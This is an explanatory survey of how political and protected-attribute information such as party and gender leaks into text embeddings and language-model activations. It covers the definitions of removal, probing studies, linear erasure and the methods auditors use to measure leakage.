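# Certifying that text representations carry no political or protected-attribute signal

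## What it means for a text representation to be free of a signal

A text representation, or embedding, is a vector of numbers that a language model computes from a text for other software to use. Search engines compare these vectors to find related documents, and classifiers take them as input in place of the words. The vectors often also carry information about the author, such as party, gender or race, even when nobody intended them to. Researchers have developed several methods for removing this information, and some come with proofs that it is gone. But the literature uses at least five definitions of removal, and evidence that a representation meets one definition often doesn't show that it meets another.

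### How a text becomes a vector

The encoder is the model that computes the vector. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that nearly all current encoders share. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) computes a vector for each token. That vector also depends on the surrounding tokens, so "bill" gets one vector in a speech to Congress and another in a restaurant review. A pooling step then merges the token vectors into one vector of fixed length. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists the common methods: averaging the token vectors, taking the vector of one special summary token or, less often, taking the maximum in each position. In *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which describes a small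 open encoder, averaging gave better results than a method with many more adjustable parameters.

The information in a vector depends on how the encoder was trained. In the usual method, contrastive training, developers feed the encoder pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, and adjust it until related texts lie close together and unrelated ones far apart. This objective does not penalise information about the author. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Medium Is Not the Message* that training tends to preserve style or source if it helps in matching texts.

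People often use vectors that someone else computed. Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for scientific papers, publishes vectors for its papers so that others can build on them (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023, *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*). Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) announced a public vector database for Wikidata, a knowledge base of about 119 million entries, and listed vandalism detection, a kind of moderation, among its possible uses. For research on politics, m-newhauser's *senator-tweets* provides a public collection of senators' tweets with ready-made vectors.

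*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an encoder plus cosine similarity (a measure of the angle between two vectors) as the core of modern systems for matching candidates to jobs. To measure how much gender information such vectors hold, *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested nine encoders on 24,000 synthetic CVs, half from each gender. Given the vector of the original biography and a few structured fields of the CV, a small neural network predicted gender with at least 96.9 percent accuracy for every encoder. Removing names, pronouns and titles lowered accuracy to between 74.5 and 80.2 percent, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

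An employer may want the attribute removed so that decisions do not depend on it, and many people would rather software didn't infer their political opinions from text they wrote about something else. Social scientists also want such signals removed so that they can compare texts by content rather than origin. When Fan and colleagues clustered senators' tweets together with summaries of congressional bills, some clusters were mostly tweets and others mostly summaries, because differences between the two sources outweighed differences in subject.

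### The idea of a fair representation

The proposal to learn a clean representation instead of correcting each decision goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). Deleting the protected attribute (a trait such as race or gender on which a decision should not depend) does not work well, because many other attributes correlate with it. Hardt, Price and Srebro call these correlated attributes redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Zemel and colleagues therefore divided the work between two parties, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. An impartial party maps each person to a new representation, and a vendor, who may care only about accuracy, builds classifiers from that representation alone.

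Zemel and colleagues represent people using a limited number of prototypes. They assign each person to a prototype at random, favoring nearby ones, and training balances three goals. Members of the protected group should be assigned to each prototype as often as everyone else, the prototypes should preserve the remaining information about people, and they should predict the outcome accurately. If the frequencies match exactly, the prototype carries no information about group membership. Zemel and colleagues hoped that such a representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

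Calling a text representation free of a signal is a promise about people whom the impartial party does not control. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, distinguish an indifferent vendor, who only maximises accuracy, from an adversarial vendor, who actively tries to discriminate. Protection against the adversarial vendor also covers the indifferent one, so the adversarial case is the one that matters. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that users may recover the attribute if their models are more powerful than those used to clean the data, which is a problem for any regulator certifying the result.

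*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation designed in advance can guarantee equal rates of favourable decisions for every possible population, regardless of computing power. If two people from different groups have different vectors, there could be a population in which everyone in the first group has the first vector and everyone in the second group has the second, so the vector completely reveals the group. A representation that assigns everybody the same vector avoids this problem but is useless. A claim that a signal is absent therefore always concerns a representation together with a population, and vectors that carry no party signal in Senate speeches may carry plenty in tweets.

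### Three sources of political signal

Political signal is anything in a representation that helps to predict party or ideology. It can come from a text's phrasing, stance or topic. Suppose a Republican senator argues for a cap on the price of insulin, in a chamber where price caps are mainly a Democratic position and Democrats give most of the speeches on drug prices. The senator may use stock phrases that other Republicans also use, which would suggest the correct party. The stance would suggest a Democrat, and so would the topic, whatever the senator said about it. A classifier that predicts party from the representation would combine all three signals.

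Which of these signals should be removed depends on the purpose. A researcher who groups speeches by subject needs to keep the topic, and one who measures support for price caps needs to keep the stance. Both correlate with party, so a method that removes everything predictive of party will damage them. Fan and colleagues model a vector as a sum of content, known confounders (such as source or author traits), unknown confounders and noise, and assume that these parts are uncorrelated. That assumption is hard to believe for topic and party, and they acknowledge that removing a confounder can distort the content when the two depend on each other.

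The labels are often proxies. A dataset may use a legislator's party to represent ideology, although members of one party disagree on many issues, or it may guess a person's race from their name or dialect. A test or proof that uses such labels applies only to the labels, not to the underlying trait.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Much of the formal work starts from the fairness of decisions. Write A for the protected attribute, Y for the true outcome (say, whether an applicant is qualified) and Ŷ for a yes-or-no decision. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in both groups:

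P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The difference between the two rates is the demographic parity gap. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could satisfy demographic parity by inviting qualified men and unqualified women at the same rate. They also object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor if the true outcome is more common in one group.

Their alternative, equalized odds, requires Ŷ and A to be independent given Y. For yes-or-no decisions, this means both groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A perfect predictor always passes. The employer who invites qualified men and unqualified women fails, because the true positive rate is 100 percent for men and zero for women.

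### The best possible attacker

An attacker, or probe, is a classifier trained on finished vectors to predict the attribute. A suitable score for it is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each of the two groups. Blind guessing scores 50 percent, even when the groups differ in size.

How well the best attacker can do depends on the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of vectors. If there are finitely many possible vectors z, with frequencies p₀(z) in one group and p₁(z) in the other, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

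d = ½ Σ |p₀(z) − p₁(z)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the groups have no vector in common. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) defines the fairness of a representation directly in terms of this distance. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, give the link to attackers:

best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ d

To see why, let S be the set of vectors for which an attacker guesses group 1. The attacker's balanced accuracy is ½ [P₀(not S) + P₁(S)], which equals ½ + ½ [P₁(S) − P₀(S)]. The difference P₁(S) − P₀(S) is largest when S contains exactly the vectors that are more common in group 1, and it then equals d.

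The same reasoning limits later decisions. A yes-or-no classifier also picks out a set S, the vectors for which its output is yes. Its demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between P₁(S) and P₀(S), which cannot exceed d. Madras and colleagues prove this bound by showing that any classifier with a large parity gap could serve as an attacker. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) uses a more general form of the same fact, that the distance between the groups' predictions is never larger than the distance between their representations. For equalized odds, Madras and colleagues compute the distance separately among people with Y = 0 and people with Y = 1, because a small distance in the whole population is not enough to limit violations of equalized odds.

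Suppose that an encoder can produce only three vectors, with these frequencies in groups A and B:

| Vector | Group A | Group B | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| v₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| v₃ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to 0.4, so the distance is 0.2 and the best balanced accuracy is 60 percent. An attacker can reach it by guessing A for v₁ and v₂ and B for v₃, which is right for 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. An employer who accepts only people with v₁ accepts 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, and no rule produces a larger gap than this 0.2. An employer who accepts people with v₁ or v₃ accepts 70 percent of each group, so a leaky representation allows unequal decisions but does not force them.

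### Five claims of absence

Leakage is how much better one can predict an attribute from a representation than by guessing from base rates. "No leakage" can mean any of the following.

Claim 1: One particular attacker, trained on particular data, does no better than guessing.

Claim 2: No linear predictor does better than a constant guess. This property is linear guardedness.

Claim 3: No predictor of any kind does better than guessing, because the vectors have the same distribution in every group. This is independence.

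Claim 4 is that the vectors add no information about the attribute once the task label is known. The task label is what the representation should help predict, such as occupation or stance on a bill.

Claim 5 is that an upper bound on leakage, computed from a finite sample, holds with a stated level of confidence against every attacker in a specified class. Such a bound is called a certificate.

A failed attack is the weakest of these, because a better attacker might succeed. In the example with three vectors, an attacker that guesses A for v₁ and v₃ and B for v₂ is right for 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. Its balanced accuracy is exactly 50 percent, although a different attacker could reach 60 percent.

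Linear guardedness covers all predictors that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, but no other kind. *LEACE* (2023) proves that it holds exactly when every group has the same mean vector, so other predictors can still recover the signal. For example, suppose each vector is a single number, which is 0 for everyone in group A, −1 for half of group B and +1 for the other half. Both means are 0, so a linear predictor fitted in the usual way will ignore the vector, but a rule that checks whether the number is zero identifies everyone's group. The total variation distance between the groups is 1, the maximum. Linear guardedness also guarantees only that no linear predictor beats a constant guess on the loss that training minimises; one can still give more correct answers. In the same example, a cutoff set by hand at 0.5 is right for all of group A and half of group B, a balanced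 accuracy of 75 percent. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) urges extreme care in relying on this kind of property, even when the later classifier is linear.

If a representation is independent of the signal, the distance between the groups' distributions is zero, no attacker can do better than guessing, and every classifier that uses only the representation satisfies demographic parity. Independence is easy to achieve if the representation doesn't have to be useful. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) observes that a mapping that assigns vectors at random deserves a perfect certificate but is worthless to anyone who receives the data. It is harder to get close to independence while keeping the information people want.

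A representation may reveal nothing about an attribute beyond what the task label reveals, but this neither implies independence from the attribute nor follows from it. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) call any additional information about the attribute conditional leakage, and illustrate it with vectors of chest X-rays shared for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube. The diagnosis alone makes a tube more likely, so conditional leakage is what the vector reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Now suppose that the task label is a person's stance on a bill, and nearly all support for the bill comes from one party. A vector that carries only the stance has no conditional leakage, but anyone who knows the voting pattern can still use it to guess the person's party. A vector can also be independent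 of an attribute and still have conditional leakage. Suppose that the task label is whether a person is qualified, half of each gender is qualified, and the vector is a single digit, 1 for qualified men and unqualified women and 0 for everyone else. The digit is independent of gender, but anyone who also knows whether the person is qualified can work out their gender from it. If a representation has no conditional leakage, every classifier that uses it alone satisfies equalized odds with respect to the task label.

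Unlike the others, a certificate allows some leakage to remain. Jovanović and colleagues want the bound to hold with high probability for the dataset at hand, for every later classifier, and without assumptions about the data distribution. They also require the bound to be below 1 to be informative, since no parity gap can exceed 1. If the certified distance is at most 0.05, for example, even the best attacker can have a balanced accuracy of no more than 52.5 percent. Without an allowance for sampling error, a property that holds in the sample may fail in the population. He and colleagues note that an eraser can make the group means exactly equal in the data used to fit it, but they may still differ in new data.

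## Where political and protected signals are found in texts and language models

The vector a fixed encoder produces from a text cannot contain more information about the author than the text does, so removing information about an attribute from the text also keeps it out of the vector. However, deleting the words that reveal the attribute may not remove all of that information. When researchers tried this with gender in online biographies, a good deal of gender information remained.

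### Gender in biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The main task was to predict from the text which of 28 occupations each person had, as recruiting software might. To hide gender, the researchers deleted each person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs", then trained classifiers to predict gender from what remained. A classifier that used only which words occur in a biography was right 65.5 percent of the time, and a neural network that processed the words in order was right 68.2 percent.

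These modest-looking figures come from a strict test. The sample contained equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so knowing a person's occupation did not help predict their gender. Any success rate above 50 percent therefore came from conditional leakage, which is information about gender beyond what the occupation reveals.

The network gave the most weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". One could delete these words too, but De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted how strongly every word correlates with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated ones would not be feasible. They suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently or specialise in different things within an occupation. Removing every trace of a specialisation would also remove information about the job.

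Later models predict gender more accurately. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, to predict gender from the same collection. It reached 99 percent accuracy on the original biographies and about 90 percent on a version without explicit gender words. The better model probably explains only part of the rise from 68 to 90 percent. Most occupations in the full collection lean towards one gender, so recognising the occupation helps a model predict gender. Jourdan and colleagues also trained the entire model to detect gender, so their figure reflects how much gender information the text contains. A vector computed for another purpose may keep less of it. The attackers of Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, which worked from finished vectors of scrubbed CVs, did less well.

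### Party in posts about other subjects

Political signal is also hard to delete, because much of it sits in text that isn't about politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to guess whether an author was a Republican or a Democrat. Some of the posts came from Debate.org, where 3,511 users had stated their party. The rest came from about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had earned approval in either a conservative or a Democratic forum, so the Reddit labels are proxies for party. The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

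On single texts, GPT-4o scored 0.647 for Debate.org and 0.624 for Reddit. It did much better when Lee and colleagues combined several texts by the same user. They had the model rate its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5, kept the texts with the highest rating and took a majority vote. This raised the score for Reddit posts on non-political topics from 0.606 to 0.799. On Debate.org, the score was almost as high for posts about religion (0.742) as for posts about politics (0.750), and lower for posts about sports, music and fashion. The results held after the researchers filtered out general posts with hidden political content. Words that made the models more confident included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift".

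A guarantee that limits what one document reveals does not limit what an author's documents reveal together. Suppose an attacker guesses an author's attribute correctly from 60 percent of single posts. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 posts by the same person would be right about 85 percent of the time. The real gain would be smaller because posts by one person resemble each other.

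Lee and colleagues looked only at the models' answers. Finding out what the numbers inside a model contain requires a probe.

### A partisan direction in Llama

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector for every token. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress through this model and saved the vector of the last token at every layer. For each layer Tam then trained a logistic regression to predict the author's party. This kind of probe learns one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant:

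P(Republican) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the saved vector, w the list of weights and b the constant. Dividing w by its own length gives a direction ŵ, and the projection

s = h · ŵ

measures how far the vector lies along that direction. Tam calls s the partisan score. Positive scores lean Republican and negative scores lean Democratic.

Tam judged the probes by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is close to that in the first layer, passes 0.92 by layer 14 and changes little afterwards. At layer 18, which Tam chose for closer study, it is 0.935 on tweets held out from training. Democratic tweets score −0.086 on average there and Republican tweets 0.080, a gap of almost two standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway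 between their averages would sort about 83 percent of the tweets correctly. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4 percent of the time, so the vectors evidently hold more information about party than the model's answers do.

It is uncertain how far the 0.935 would carry over to other authors. Tam does not report whether each member's tweets were kept entirely in either the training or the test data. If they were not, the probe could have scored higher by recognising particular politicians, their home states or their favourite slogans. Members of Congress also tweet as party representatives, unlike most people.

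Tam also tried a simpler direction, the difference between the two parties' mean vectors, and got an AUC of only 0.715 at layer 18. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. The AUC may also be low because the mean difference runs along directions in which tweets vary a lot for reasons unrelated to party, and a trained probe learns to give those directions less weight. Either way, an auditor who tested only the mean difference would badly underestimate the signal.

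Tam trained a sparse autoencoder to see what the partisan direction consists of. This network rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. The dictionary had 32,768 features, and each tweet could use only 64. The features come without labels, so Tam read the thirty tweets that activated each one most strongly. Of the ten features with the largest weights for predicting party, five had a recognisable political theme and responded almost exclusively to one party's tweets. One responded to attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration and censorship, and its thirty top tweets were all Republican. Another responded to appeals about voting rights, and its thirty top tweets were all Democratic. The other five were harder to interpret, including one that responded to heated rhetoric from both parties.

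A probe that used only the autoencoder's features had an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, so the autoencoder missed some of the signal. The signal it captured is a mixture of topic, stance and phrasing, so deleting the partisan direction will delete some of each.

### Neutral output and neutral representation

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers usually give it alignment training, which teaches it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training. Both versions completed 84 unfinished sentences about contested issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak, and Tam projected each version's layer 18 vectors onto the direction ŵ from the earlier study.

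The model without alignment training, known as the base model, often took sides. It predicted that Medicare for All would be a disaster, and it completed a sentence about abortion access by calling it a right. The aligned model answered political prompts with descriptions or with arguments from both sides. Its scores also covered a much narrower range:

| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
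| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |

The narrower range does not mean less leakage. Shrinking every score to a quarter of its size would keep the scores in the same order, so the AUC would not change and an attacker would do just as well. The 84 prompts cannot measure leakage either, because they have no Republican and Democratic authors to tell apart. The relevant figure is the AUC of 0.935, which comes from the aligned model. That model wrote balanced text on all 84 prompts, yet a linear probe can read a politician's party from its vectors. Neutral output is therefore no evidence of a neutral representation, and an audit that only reads what a model writes cannot find this kind of signal.

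The comparison with the base model does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that alignment training leaves the base model's partisan direction in place. Tam fitted the probe only on the aligned model, and warns in a footnote that the base model's scores should not be read as partisan. Establishing the claim would require a probe trained on the base model. The size of the reduction is also sensitive to extreme values, since a single prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, sets the upper end of the range at 1.253.

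The aligned model's mean score of 0.169 lies on the Republican side, although the texts are balanced. Tam used the sparse autoencoder to split the score into parts. About two thirds of it is a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet and is the same for every prompt. Another quarter comes from the features, mostly from a single one that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal investigative prose. Among the top tweets for this feature, 18 were Republican and 2 Democratic. The five features with clear political themes were inactive on all 84 prompts. The aligned model apparently scores as slightly Republican in part because it writes in the format of an official letter. Format can still help an attacker, even though it is unrelated to anyone's opinions.

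### Ideology attached to names

A text can also carry political signal because of the people it mentions. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three open models to write statements by 552 named American politicians, and recorded the models' internal activations before they began writing each statement. The politicians were the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president. The researchers labeled each politician with a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

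Kim and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. The best probes ranked unseen lawmakers in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 when the labels were randomly shuffled. A model might have memorised published scores for lawmakers, so the researchers also applied the probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant by Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels rate articles.

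Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones. For Llama 2, the best correlations were 0.855 and 0.854. This is mildly encouraging for methods that remove only linear signal, since the information seems to be mostly in a form they can remove. But it does not show how much would remain after removal, because a nonlinear probe can predict well from a strong linear signal without picking up fainter traces of ideology.

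Because the prompts contain little besides a name, these probes detect what the model has stored about a public figure, not political signals in anyone's writing. Nourji (2026) repeated the experiment in a Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, and added a control in which the models only had to reverse the letters of the politician's name. The best probes still recovered ideology with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the original prompt. Correlations were lower for members of the European Parliament, between 0.42 and 0.67. Nourji suspects that this is because European politicians appear less often in English training text. The age of the data does not seem to be the reason, since members of Congress from the same years gave results close to those from recent years.

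The vector of a neutral document, such as a committee meeting agenda, may carry political signal just because the document names politicians. The strength of that signal probably depends on how well the encoder's training data covered those people, so a test on texts that name many American senators may not predict the results for texts about politicians from other countries.

### One axis and changing contexts

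The probes described so far place texts and people on a single line from left to right. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that such a line mixes different concepts. They cite France's National Front, which many people call far right although it supports some left-leaning economic policies. They sorted about 10,000 statements into economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions, and derived separate directions for these in eight open models. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, pro-market statements, which they class as right-leaning, overlapped with statements supporting civil liberty, which they class as left-leaning. Removing a single left–right direction might therefore leave an author's views on taxes or free speech readable.

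A direction may also work for one task and fail on another. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested a liberal–conservative direction on several tasks. According to Nourji, it carried over to detecting bias but not to simulating how people vote.

A text's representation can also change with the instructions that precede it. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave eight open models a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, then measured where 9,493 common words lay on scales such as liberal to conservative and good to bad. In Llama 3.1 8B without any instruction, these two scales had a correlation of only 0.02. Under the liberal persona, words closer to the liberal end were also closer to the good end, with a correlation of 0.75, while under the conservative persona, words closer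 to the conservative end were closer to the good end, with a correlation of 0.79.

This matters for anyone who trains a probe once and then relies on it. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements, using uncontroversial facts and no persona. On similar facts, the probes stayed accurate under both a liberal and a conservative persona, though one fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona. On disputed claims, such as those about election integrity or climate change, their readings changed with the persona. The persona changed the vectors, so the same linear probe gave claims that liberals tend to endorse a median probability of truth of 86 percent without a persona, 98 percent under the liberal one, and well below 50 percent under the conservative one.

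Kozlowski and colleagues tested truth and morality, so their results do not measure how well a probe for party works when the persona changes. But the risk is similar, and a routine check on ordinary examples would hardly have detected it. Some encoders also take an instruction before the text, and a result obtained with one instruction may not hold for another.

### Presence and use

Political and protected signals also appear in the vectors that encoders output for other software to use. These vectors are distinct from a chat model's internal activations, although many encoders start from chat models. Apart from the CVs, researchers have found leakage in vectors from DeepMoji, an encoder trained to predict emoji, and an ideology subspace in embeddings built from Reddit data.

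In all these cases, a successful probe proves that a signal is present but not that the model uses it, as Nourji states explicitly. Later layers may not use information that a probe can read. To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers intervene in the computation. Kim and colleagues and Tam both pushed the activations along the direction their probes had found while the model was writing, and the text often shifted to the left or right accordingly. This is good evidence that the direction can influence what a model writes.

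Deleting the direction worked less reliably. Some completions in *The Amplifying Mirror* kept a partisan slant after Tam removed the component along ŵ. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy other dimensions, or that later layers may rebuild it. Removing one direction may therefore not be enough to clean a representation.

In *The Neutral Mask*, pushing along individual political features changed the base model's output but hardly affected the aligned model's. Tam concludes that alignment training severs the link between partisan structure and output. That conclusion seems too strong, because pushing along the whole direction reversed the same aligned model's position on some issues in the earlier study. Tam's results show at most that the link is weaker for the few features tested one at a time.

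A model can use a protected attribute without treating the groups differently. The occupation classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues gave weight to the word "women" even for occupations in which it recognised men and women about equally well. In other occupations the gaps were large. With names and pronouns left in, one classifier recognised 71 percent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 percent of the female ones, so women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons but 11.6 percent of those it recognised. Deleting the explicit gender words reduced these gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but some large ones remained.

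A claim that a signal is absent depends more on whether the vectors contain the signal than on whether the model uses it. Even if a model does not use the party information in its vectors, anyone who receives the vectors can train a new classifier on them, as the adversarial vendor described by Madras and colleagues would.

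## How leakage is measured and what a failed attack shows

To find out how well a recipient of text vectors could guess the writers' party or gender, an auditor has to train and test attack models. The result depends on the data, the attack models and the measure of success, and a careless choice of any of these can make leaky vectors look clean.

### Separate data for each step

The auditor first freezes the encoder and any eraser, a function that changes the encoder's output vectors to remove an attribute. The auditor then trains attackers from scratch on texts that were not used to fit the eraser. At least one attacker should be nonlinear, since an eraser may hide an attribute only from linear predictors. The auditor picks the attacker that performs best on a separate validation set, then scores it on texts by people who appear in none of the earlier sets.

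He and colleagues followed this procedure with vectors of face photographs and chest X-rays. They ran it five times, each time with a different fifth of the people as the test set, and divided the data roughly as follows:

| Share of the data | Use |
|---|---|
| 58% | Fitting the eraser and training classifiers for the permitted task |
| 6% | Selecting the task classifiers |
| 14% | Training the attackers |
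| 2% | Selecting the attackers |
| 20% | Scoring |

If texts by one person appear in both the training and the test data, the attacker may recognise the person instead of the attribute. This could have happened in Tam's test on congressional tweets. An auditor who tries twenty attackers and reports the highest test score will overstate that attacker's ability, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Selecting the attacker on validation data prevents this, but only if there are enough data. In the X-ray experiment, so few validation images showed a chest tube without a collapsed lung that He and colleagues had to select attackers by overall performance, which sometimes favoured logistic regression over a stronger neural network. For one encoder, the selected attackers had an AUROC (which Tam calls AUC) of 0.648 among patients with the same diagnosis, while the network alone reached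 0.731.

### Why a linear probe reads 0.5 on the eraser's own data

A common shortcut is to fit a linear eraser, train a linear probe on the same vectors and check that it does no better than guessing. It never will, because of how linear erasers work. Suppose the probe is a logistic regression that gives text i, with vector xᵢ, a probability pᵢ of belonging to group 1. Let aᵢ be 1 if the text does belong to group 1 and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the weights until the slope of the loss is zero, and that slope is

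Σ (pᵢ − aᵢ) xᵢ

A probe can ignore the vectors and give every text the base rate n₁/n, where n₁ of the n texts belong to group 1. The gradient of its logistic loss with respect to the weights, summed over the texts, is then n₁ times the difference between the mean of all the vectors and the mean of group 1. A linear eraser makes the group means equal on its fitting data, so this gradient is zero. Because the loss is convex, no other linear probe can do better on that data. The fully trained probe therefore gives every text the same score, which makes the AUROC 0.5.

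Using this shortcut, He et al. got exactly 0.5 for every pair of face attributes and every encoder. On new people, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The 0.5 scores therefore show only that the eraser's arithmetic was correct.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy can miss leakage when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose Republicans wrote 10 percent of the texts, Democrats wrote the rest, and the encoder can produce only two vectors, each for half of the texts. Republicans wrote 5 percent of the texts with the first vector and 15 percent of those with the second. No attacker can exceed 90 percent accuracy, the same as always guessing Democrat, even though a text with the second vector is three times as likely to come from a Republican. Balanced accuracy, which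 averages the accuracy for each group, detects this difference. An attacker that guesses Republican only for the second vector is right for 75 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats, so its balanced accuracy is 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for always guessing Democrat.

Balanced accuracy depends on where the attacker sets its cutoff. AUROC doesn't, because it depends only on how the attacker ranks the texts, with tied pairs counting as half. It also doesn't depend on group sizes, but it can miss a signal that an attacker could exploit with a suitable cutoff. In the earlier example, group A has the number 0 and group B has −1 or +1. A random member of B scores above a random member of A exactly half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5, although a cutoff at 0.5 gives a balanced accuracy of 75 percent.

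### Measures based on information

A probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising its training examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for 0.9. The receiver also needs the probe, so the count must reflect the probe's complexity too. In the simpler of their two methods, sender and receiver train identical probes on the first 0.1 percent of the data and use them to encode the labels up to the 0.2 percent mark. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels have arrived, so the code is shorter when the probe needs fewer examples to predict the labels well.

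Voita and Titov compared probe accuracy with code length on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They used two tasks: predicting a word's part of speech, and a control in which each word had a randomly chosen tag, so a probe could only memorise. For the lowest layer, accuracy was higher on the control, at 96.3 percent against 93.7, but the code was also much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe designs at this layer, the ranking of the two tasks by accuracy was wrong in eight, while the ranking by code length was correct in all ten.

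An auditor can use code length to gauge how much labelled data and effort an attacker needs. A long code alone should not reassure anyone, since the probe was right 96.3 percent of the time on the task with the longer code. Testing on unseen people already deals with an attacker that only memorises authors.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a whole class of predictors could extract. For a class V, vectors X and attribute A, the usable information is

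I_V(X → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | X)

H_V(A) is the smallest average log loss (the same −log p as above) that any predictor in V can achieve without the vectors, and H_V(A | X) is the smallest with them. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information, which is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent. Xu and colleagues compare the restricted version to intercepting encrypted messages. The messages contain the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from them.

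*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but low usable information. In an extreme case, one group is encoded as 0 and the other as −1 or +1 equally often. If the two groups are equally large, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued attribute, but logistic regression can use none of it. Squaring the numbers makes all of it usable. Processing can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, so zero usable information for linear predictors does not protect against someone who transforms the vectors first.

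| Measure | Value when the attacker learns nothing | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of the largest group | The one tested, at one cutoff |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | The one tested, at one cutoff |
| AUROC | 0.5 | The one tested, by its ranking of the texts |
| Code length | Length of the code without the vectors | One design and training method, with growing amounts of data |
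| Usable information | 0 | Every predictor in the stated class |
| Mutual information | 0 | Every predictor |

The last two rows describe quantities for the whole population, but an auditor has only a sample. For usable information, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the population value if the class of predictors is simple enough and the sample is large enough. Their guarantee can be loose. For linear predictors, with vectors and labels of length at most 1, it allows an error of about 0.35 for 10,000 examples at 95 percent confidence, although the quantity can't exceed 0.5. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, which uses this measure to define protection against a class of predictors, leaves precise guarantees for finite datasets to future research.

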